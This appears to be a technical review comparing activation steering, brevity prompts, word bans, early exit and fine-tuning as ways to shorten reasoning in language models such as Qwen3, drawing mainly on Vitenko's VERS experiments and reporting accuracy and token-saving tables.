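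Inserting "Wait" raised the share of MATH-500 responses with self-checking phrases from 10% to 48%, but accuracy fell. The added phrases resembled checks but did little to help. Adding the fading amplification gave the best accuracy on all three tests, though the gains were modest, with 14 more problems solved on MATH-500, 5 more on AMC 2023 and 11 more on GPQA Diamond.

The chains of thought are shorter than the paper's title suggests. With the full method, MATH-500 responses averaged 369 tokens, up from 328. Qwen3-8B used over 4,000 tokens per response on the same test with thinking on, and 958 with it off. Zhao and colleagues made a base model check its work more often and somewhat more usefully, but they did not turn it into a reasoning model.

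### Training only a steering vector

Another approach keeps the usual reinforcement learning but freezes the model's weights and trains only a steering vector, which is the same for every question. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, earlier work found that one such vector per layer can match full training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, so this means training about 100,000 numbers, compared with the model's 7 billion weights. These vectors could hardly store much new mathematics, so most of the knowledge behind the improvement must already be in the model.

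The study then trained a vector at each layer separately to find out what each one does. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. It mostly made the word "To" more likely at the start of the response. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

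In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the same word made distilled reasoning models switch to short solutions, and their accuracy fell. A textbook-style solution is better than what a base model would otherwise write, but worse than what a model trained on R1's long responses would. A large gain on a benchmark can therefore come from getting a model to start the right kind of text, without any long reasoning.

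Vectors at earlier layers work in more complicated ways. A vector at the second-to-last layer produced a larger gain than one at the last layer, and also favoured words that continue a calculation over words that end it. Several single vectors matched vectors at all layers when the model always chose the most probable token, but none quite did when it sampled tokens at random. Part of what full training adds is therefore less randomness in the choice of words.

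Vectors also transferred between related models, with mixed success. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the chat version 94% as much as the chat version's own vectors did. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from the same family share some of the structure that the vectors depend on, but further training can change it.

### Does training create reasoning?

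The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities easier to call on. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that models trained this way don't solve more problems than their base models when both get many attempts per problem. That would make sense if training mainly made the model more likely to give good answers that the base model could already produce.

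Distillation is a harder case because a distilled model learns from the responses of a much larger one, which may use methods that the smaller model's base version rarely or never produces. The low recovery in distilled models fits this explanation, but poor steering vectors could also explain it. A failure to induce a behaviour by steering is weaker evidence than a success, because a different vector might have worked.

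A model also has to learn when to use an ability. A base model that can check a calculation, but does so at the wrong moments, will still get hard problems wrong. In the tests with random timing, the right vectors made the smaller model perform worse than no steering. Reinforcement learning can therefore add something essential by teaching the model this timing, even if the base model could already perform every step.

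A stricter test would start with problems that a base model fails to solve in, say, a thousand attempts. If steering without help from a reasoning model solved some of them, the ability must have been present in the base model but very hard to reach by sampling. If only the fully trained model solved them, training more likely added something new. None of these studies ran this test, and most of their evidence comes from mathematics and Qwen models.

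## Steering and prompting tested on the same questions

Someone who wants shorter reasoning can ask for it, so researchers need to compare steering with a good prompt. Few have done this on the same model and questions. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran the most thorough comparison so far. Steering saved more tokens than asking for brevity, but it usually reduced accuracy more.

### What a fair comparison needs

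Researchers should test every method on the same questions and the same model, alongside a new run with no intervention. Scores from different papers can't replace these runs, because even the unsteered scores differ between papers. Researchers should also choose the steering strength on a separate set of questions.

The token count has to include the visible answer and any text that a method generates and then discards. A failed response that loops until it reaches the token limit is very long and has no answer, so leaving it out makes a method's responses look shorter and more accurate. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) excludes failed responses from its length measurements but reports how many there were as a second main result. Vitenko includes them in the average length and marks them wrong.

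Researchers should fix the acceptable loss of accuracy before the test. Vitenko set it at 2 percentage points and required the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to lie above −2. A change of −0.78 points with an interval from −1.29 to −0.27 passes, although the loss is probably real. A change of −1.45 points with an interval from −2.60 to −0.35 fails, because the true loss could be more than 2 points.

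Random vectors of the same length, added in the same places, show whether any large disturbance would have shortened the output.

The comparison also needs a prompt with instructions on how to reason. Lin and colleagues' steering beat two methods they describe as prompt-based, forced stopping and adding "Wait", but neither includes such instructions. So the result doesn't show that steering is better than asking for brevity.

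A trained effort setting would be an even more useful baseline, but nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of steering with one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would suit this test because they have both trained effort levels and open weights.

### Prompts in earlier comparisons

Tu and colleagues included a prompt called Chain of Draft, which limits each reasoning step to a few words. The table compares it with SEAL, which steers the model away from reflection and changes of approach. Average token counts are in brackets.

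| Model and method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.0% (3,955) | 90.6% (1,214) | 50.0% (13,008) |
| with Chain of Draft | 81.8% (1,976) | 85.4% (301) | 53.3% (11,419) |
| with SEAL | 91.6% (2,943) | 88.8% (889) | 43.3% (11,092) |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0% (4,267) | 96.8% (1,505) | 73.3% (13,364) |
| with Chain of Draft | 94.8% (3,662) | 96.5% (617) | 63.3% (11,029) |
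| with SEAL | 93.0% (3,667) | 96.3% (1,231) | 63.3% (12,064) |

On QwQ-32B, the prompt did at least as well as SEAL on all three tests and used half as many tokens on GSM8K. On the smaller model, the prompt lost 10 points on MATH-500, though it shortened the responses much more than SEAL did. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the prompt reduced token use on MATH-500 by 34% and lost 0.6 points, while Tu and colleagues' DyCon reduced it by 10% with no loss.

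Prompts with a numerical budget have done worse. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares one with its own method, NoWait, which bans words that introduce reflection. On AIME 2024, the budget prompt cut QwQ-32B-Preview's token use by 3%, and NoWait cut it by 36%. The paper concludes that reasoning models respond less to prompts than ordinary models do. This may be true of budgets, which models often overrun, but the Chain of Draft results show that it isn't true of prompts in general.

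For behaviours other than reasoning length, whether steering or prompting works better depends on the task. The best vectors in *Steer Like the LLM* compare well with prompting at giving a model a persona, but prompting is better for complex instructions. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), combining the two methods changed behaviour most in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in a 70-billion-parameter one it changed behaviour slightly less than steering alone.

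### From an edited explanation to a steering vector

VERS ("verbalize, edit, reconstruct, steer") builds on the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes a hidden state in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from that description. A researcher can therefore specify a change to a hidden state by editing its description.

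Vitenko trained an autoencoder for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, and used it to make a steering vector:

1. Take one correct response to an AIME problem and find the 35 paragraph breaks after which the next paragraph starts with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But".
2. Have the verbalizer describe the hidden state at each break. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next.
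3. Replace that paragraph with a fixed text predicting that the model will continue the derivation.
4. Rebuild a hidden state from each version of the description, and subtract the original from the edited one.
5. Scale the 35 differences to length 1, average them, and scale the average to length 1.

The result is a fixed vector *N*. During generation, a program adds it at every paragraph break in the thinking block after the first 256 tokens:

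new state = old state + strength × (length of old state) × *N*

If the state is (3, 4), its length is 5. With *N* = (0, 1) and a strength of 1, the new state is (3, 9). A strength of 1 therefore adds a vector as long as the state. This is a large change, but paragraph breaks are only about 3 to 5% of all tokens. The autoencoder isn't needed at this stage.

Single edits had roughly the intended effect. At breaks where the model was about to write "Wait", 96.5% of continuations expressed doubt in the next paragraph. Adding the difference from one edit at a strength of 0.25 reduced this to 74.2%, while a random vector reduced it only to 94.1%. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit that predicted doubt raised the share from 8.8% to 35.1%.

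The choice of response mattered little. Vectors built from up to 297 responses had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with one another and shortened the output by similar amounts. The vectors varied more with the wording of the replacement text, with an average similarity of 0.754 across five paraphrases.

It is unclear whether the descriptions of the hidden states are necessary. The autoencoder recovers 63% of the variation in hidden states on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning. Vitenko didn't test whether the reconstructor would give an equally good vector from two handwritten texts, one about checking and one about continuing.

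Vitenko compared VERS with a standard difference-of-means vector, computed from 297 responses using states before ordinary paragraphs and states before "Wait". In a test on 150 questions, both vectors removed about 90% of the paragraphs that began with doubt, but VERS shortened the median thinking block by 55% and the difference-of-means vector shortened it by 27%. Removing expressions of doubt therefore doesn't explain all of the reduction from VERS.

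### Results on GSM8K and MATH-500

The prompt in the main comparison added two sentences to the system prompt: "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." Vitenko tested two wordings on 400 development questions and chose this one because it saved 30.3% of the tokens, while the other saved 5.9%. Vitenko tuned the steering vector more, trying 16 combinations of strength and starting point. Testing more wordings might have produced a better prompt.

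Qwen3-1.7B answered each GSM8K question four times under each condition. The model had solved the 997 easier questions in all four attempts in an earlier run. The other 322 include every question it had failed at least once in that run.

| Questions | Accuracy with no control | VERS: tokens saved | VERS: accuracy change | Prompt: tokens saved | Prompt: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,319 | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
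| 997 easier | 99.1% | 42.6% | −1.03 | 36.6% | −0.98 |
| 322 harder | 63.3% | 51.0% | −0.16 | 32.1% | +2.64 |

The prompt lowered accuracy by about 1 point on the easier questions and raised it on the harder ones, for an overall change of −0.09 points. VERS lost about as much on the easier questions but had no such gain on the harder ones, where it was 2.80 points less accurate than the prompt (interval 0.16 to 5.43). The prompt was probably better on the harder questions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

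Both methods stayed within the 2-point tolerance on the full test. VERS reduced token use by 11 percentage points more than the prompt did, but its accuracy was 0.73 points lower, a difference of about 10 questions out of 1,319. For many uses, that trade-off would hardly justify setting up steering.

On MATH-500, where the model scored 91.15% with no control and averaged 5,602 tokens, every method that saved tokens lost accuracy:

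| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (95% interval) | Doubt paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 31.3% | −3.05 (−4.40 to −1.70) | 89% |
| Difference of means | 20.1% | −1.45 (−2.60 to −0.35) | 77% |
| Brevity prompt | 23.9% | −1.75 (−3.05 to −0.45) | 29% |
| Three random vectors | −7.6 to −5.2% | 0.00 to +0.35 | −5 to 33% |

None of the three methods that saved tokens stayed within the tolerance. The random vectors made the responses longer, so VERS doesn't shorten reasoning merely by disturbing the model. The prompt saved almost a quarter of the tokens but removed only 29% of the paragraphs that began with doubt. It must have shortened the responses mostly in other ways, perhaps by making each step shorter.

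VERS reduced accuracy mostly on the hardest problems. Accuracy was unchanged at level 1, fell by 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0 points at levels 2 to 4, and fell by 8.2 points at level 5. Level 5 also had the smallest saving, at 24.8%.

### A word ban, SEAL and early exit

Vitenko also compared VERS with three published kinds of control, again on Qwen3-1.7B but with 400 other problems from the MATH test set.

The first is a word ban modelled on NoWait. For NoWait, Wang, Feng and colleagues listed the most frequent reflection words in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. They searched each model's vocabulary for every token containing one of these words, removed accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", and set the logits of the rest to a large negative number. Vitenko used a shorter list of eight words and tested two versions of the ban. One blocked the words everywhere, and the other blocked them only at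 the start of a paragraph, where VERS also acts.

The second is SEAL. The third is DEER, an early-exit method. As *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes it, when the model writes a word such as "wait", DEER has it write a trial answer at that point. DEER then averages the model's confidence over the answer's tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold, 0.95 in this comparison, DEER ends the thinking. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and lets the model continue thinking.

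Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident, so confidence alone is a poor signal for when to stop thinking. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), DEER therefore also requires them to generate the end-of-thinking token after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using only the token requirement was more accurate than using only confidence.

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, strength 1 | 32.2% | −3.12 |
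| VERS, strength 0.5 | 29.8% | −1.62 |
| Word ban at paragraph starts | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 |
| SEAL, default strength | 16.4% | −1.06 |
| SEAL, tuned strength | 18.6% | −1.75 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 |

Halving the strength of VERS kept most of the token savings and recovered about half of the lost accuracy. At this strength, it saved clearly more tokens than the tuned version of SEAL or the limited word ban, with no clear difference in accuracy. DEER was the better choice for saving as many tokens as possible, even counting the trial answers it discarded, though the token count doesn't include the time lost by stopping to write them.

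This comparison did not include the brevity prompt, but the prompt's MATH-500 result allows a rough estimate, because the two sets of problems have the same mix of difficulty levels and VERS at strength 1 did almost equally well on both. The prompt saved 23.9% of the tokens and lost 1.75 points, while VERS at half strength saved about 6 percentage points more for a similar loss. Steering may therefore have a modest advantage over the prompt on MATH problems, though the prompt and half-strength VERS were never tested on the same questions.

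Counting English words can miss some of a model's checking, as one problem about the area of an ellipse shows. The model reached the correct answer, 15π, with every method. VERS at half strength and the limited word ban both removed all the paragraphs counted as doubt. But the model still checked the result once under VERS, using geometry and none of the listed words, and under the ban it went on checking in Chinese.

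### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Early exit saves tokens safely only if the remaining reasoning is useless. To test this, Vitenko had the model think about 387 development questions and asked for its current answer at every paragraph break, without keeping the replies in its reasoning. Vitenko counted an answer as settled once four in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. The model then continued from the same text in five ways.

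| Continuation | Accuracy | Further thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the thinking and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Think normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Think with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |
| Think with the difference of means | 54.5% | 1,468 |

Returning the settled answer scored 13.7 points lower than thinking normally. Letting the model write out a full answer after its thinking ended reduced the loss to 3.9 points. Further reasoning therefore corrected some settled answers.

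VERS removed 75% of the further thinking with almost no change in accuracy. The interval for that change runs from −3.2 to +2.7 points, so we can't quite rule out a loss similar to that from ending the thinking, but shortening this part of the reasoning looks safer than ending it. The ordinary difference of means also preserved accuracy, so the advantage isn't specific to VERS.

The test doesn't measure DEER's losses. It uses a different stopping rule, agreement between four answers, and its questions were hard for the model, which solves only about 55% of the development set. It also leaves out the brevity prompt, which might have shortened the same reasoning.

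### Larger models and harder problems

A vector from Qwen3-1.7B doesn't fit a larger model, whose hidden states contain more numbers. Vitenko ran the same text through both models and fitted a linear map from one set of states to the other, using about 46,700 token positions for each larger model:

large state ≈ *W* × (small state) + *b*

The vector for the larger model is *WN*, rescaled to length 1. The constant *b* cancels because *N* is a difference between two states. The strength still had to be tuned separately for each model.

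The table compares results on the 400 MATH problems with results on 128 problems from the AIME, AMC and HMMT mathematics competitions. Each cell gives the accuracy with no control, the change in accuracy with VERS, and the tokens saved.

| Model | Strength | MATH problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 90.2%, −2.1, 30.2% | 50.0%, −7.0, 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 97.8%, −0.1, 31.9% | 72.7%, −3.2, 11.1% |
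| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 99.0%, −0.6, 30.2% | 76.6%, −5.4, 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.5 | 99.2%, −0.8, 35.1% | 83.4%, −5.6, 22.5% |

The saving on MATH carried over to every model. Random vectors sent through the same maps made responses longer, which shows that the maps alone don't produce the effect. A difference-of-means vector computed directly in the 8-billion-parameter model saved 26.7%, so most of the benefit in that model didn't require an autoencoder or a map.

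The small losses on MATH are less reassuring because the larger models solve nearly all of these problems anyway. On the competition problems, VERS lost 3 to 7 points at every size and saved much less. Other controls also lost points there on the smallest model: 6.5 for the word ban at paragraph starts, 4.3 for SEAL, and 2.2 for DEER, though DEER's loss is small enough to be chance. Vitenko didn't report the brevity prompt on the competition problems, so its effect on accuracy on the hardest questions is unknown.

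This is likely because hard problems need more of their checks. But steering also damaged the text in other ways. At strength 1, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses to the competition problems. Halving the strength still left a loss of 5.6 points. At strength 2, the largest model hit the token limit in 39% of its responses, often because it was repeating itself.

Reversing the vector to get more checking didn't help either. On the development questions, the reversed vector at strength 0.25 nearly doubled the number of doubt paragraphs, from 28.7 to 53.2 per response, and made responses 35% longer. Accuracy fell by 0.62 points, well within the noise. At strength 1, 55% of responses reached the limit and accuracy fell by 5 points. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different vector. Small strengths changed reasoning length with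 little effect on accuracy, while the extra length at high strengths came from loops.

### Starting later, and changing the text instead

If steering does the most harm while the model is still choosing an approach, starting it later should help. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested this with a confidence vector in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They used three 32-billion-parameter models. Each time a model proposed an answer in its thinking, they added a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The vector is the average state after high ratings minus the average state after low ones.

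Steering toward confidence from the first token shortened three models' responses by an average of 8.4 to 20.0% across five tests. On AIME 2026, the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began only after 5,000 tokens, it scored 79.2%, but its average reduction in length across the tests fell from 15.2% to 7.1%. The 5-point drop on AIME is only six responses, since the model answered each of the 30 problems four times. Averaged over all five tests, though, the delay reduced the accuracy loss in all three models.

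Vitenko found no consistent benefit from delaying, but the longest delay tested was 1,024 tokens, and most questions came from GSM8K.

Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with changes to the reasoning text. At points where a model had proposed an answer and was about to backtrack, they either inserted a sentence confidently restating the answer or steered a single token. In all three models, the inserted sentence was better at getting the model to finish thinking within the next 128 tokens. Steering was much better at making the next word something other than "Wait" or "But". Steering also worked better than a hedged sentence at making a model doubt an answer it was about to accept.

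A control can therefore look stronger or weaker depending on whether one measures the next word or the end of the thinking. Also, an ordinary user can't insert sentences into a model's thinking at chosen points, so the comparison isn't quite between steering and prompting.

### Trying to spare the useful checks

VERS would do less damage if it removed only the checks that achieve nothing. Vitenko looked for these in 1,000 responses to harder MATH training problems. For each of 43,539 checks, a program asked the model for its answer just before the check and again up to four paragraphs later.

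| Answer before and after the check | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.8% |
| Right both times | 41.4% |
| Wrong both times | 55.6% |
| Right, then wrong | 1.2% |

A linear probe on the hidden state at each paragraph break predicted whether the model was about to begin a useful check, meaning one that turns a wrong answer into a right one. The probe's AUC was 0.84, which means that it scores a randomly chosen break before a useful check higher than a randomly chosen other break 84% of the time.

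Vitenko used the probe to pause steering for four paragraph breaks whenever the probe's score was in roughly the top 10%. The control version paused steering at random for about the same total share of breaks. On 400 hard MATH problems, the probe version was 1.0 point less accurate than the control, a difference that could be due to chance. The probe version also saved fewer tokens (20.1% versus 29.5%).

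The probe failed here because only about 5 of every 1,000 paragraph breaks come just before a useful check. If the probe flags 100 of those breaks and catches 36.6% of the useful checks, as it did on new responses, about two of the flags are correct and about 98 are false alarms. Steering then pauses at all 100 breaks. Compared with random pauses, the probe preserved twice as many useful checks per response (0.48 instead of 0.24), but also 2.6 times as many checks of answers that were already right.

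Another attempt built the vector from only unnecessary checks. But vectors built from useful and from unnecessary checks had cosine similarities of 0.98 to 0.99, so leaving out the useful ones barely changed the vector. The hidden states contain some information about which checks will help, but the average difference used for steering doesn't distinguish useful checks from unnecessary ones.

### Moving the change into the weights

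Vitenko comes closest to testing a trained control by fine-tuning on steered responses. Qwen3-8B generated responses to 6,268 MATH training questions with and without steering. Vitenko then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the shortest correct steered responses and another on the shortest correct unsteered ones.

On 1,000 new MATH problems, the copy trained on steered responses used 33.2% fewer tokens with no vector added and lost 0.85 points. The copy trained on normal responses used only 0.2% fewer tokens. A third copy, trained to favor shorter correct responses over much longer ones, used 8.5% fewer tokens and lost 0.12 points. On harder problems, the first copy lost 1.44 points, and the interval extended past the 2-point tolerance.

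Steering can therefore produce training data for a model that later needs no steering. But users can't adjust that model's reasoning effort from one request to the next, which a trained effort setting would allow.

### Practical costs

| Control | Access needed | Preparation for a new model | Extra cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity prompt | The prompt | Testing a few wordings | A few more input tokens |
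| Trained effort setting | A model that offers one | None for the user | None |
| Word ban | Next-token logits | A list of matching tokens | Very small |
| DEER | Control over generation and token probabilities | A confidence threshold | Trial answers |
| Steering vector | Hidden states | A vector, layers and a strength | Very small |

The main obstacle to steering is access to a model's hidden states. Users of commercial models can write a prompt or choose an effort level, but they normally can't change hidden states, so steering is mostly an option for people who run open models themselves and for companies that develop or host models.

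The added computation is a much smaller problem. Adding a vector takes one addition for each number in the hidden state, a tiny fraction of the network's total computation. Cheng and colleagues report a negligible effect on speed in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Lin and colleagues also steered in vLLM, as did Vitenko, who counted tokens but didn't measure the time saved.

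Steering takes more preparation than prompting. The autoencoder behind VERS needed about 900,000 text positions and a training run on two A100 GPUs, and each larger model needed its own map and steering strength. Using a difference of means avoids the autoencoder but still requires sample responses and a search for the right settings. Prompts also need testing, as the gap between savings of 30.3% and 5.9% shows, but trying another wording requires no new code.

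A prompt is also easier to inspect than a steering vector, because anyone can read the instruction, while the vector is a list of numbers. Effort settings are also harder to inspect than a prompt. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a "credence good", meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Users of commercial models don't see how much reasoning they receive or whether it helped, but someone who steers an open model can read the whole thinking block and count its tokens.

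VERS may not solve this problem, even though its vector comes from a readable edit, because the descriptions may not be faithful. In one of Vitenko's examples, the verbalizer correctly described a moment of contradiction but quoted a sentence that wasn't in the response. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more serious problem. Autoencoders that started from deliberately implausible descriptions rebuilt hidden states almost as accurately as normal autoencoders did, although 99.3% of their statements were implausible. Knowing which words someone edited therefore doesn't establish what the vector changes, so users still have to test the steered model.
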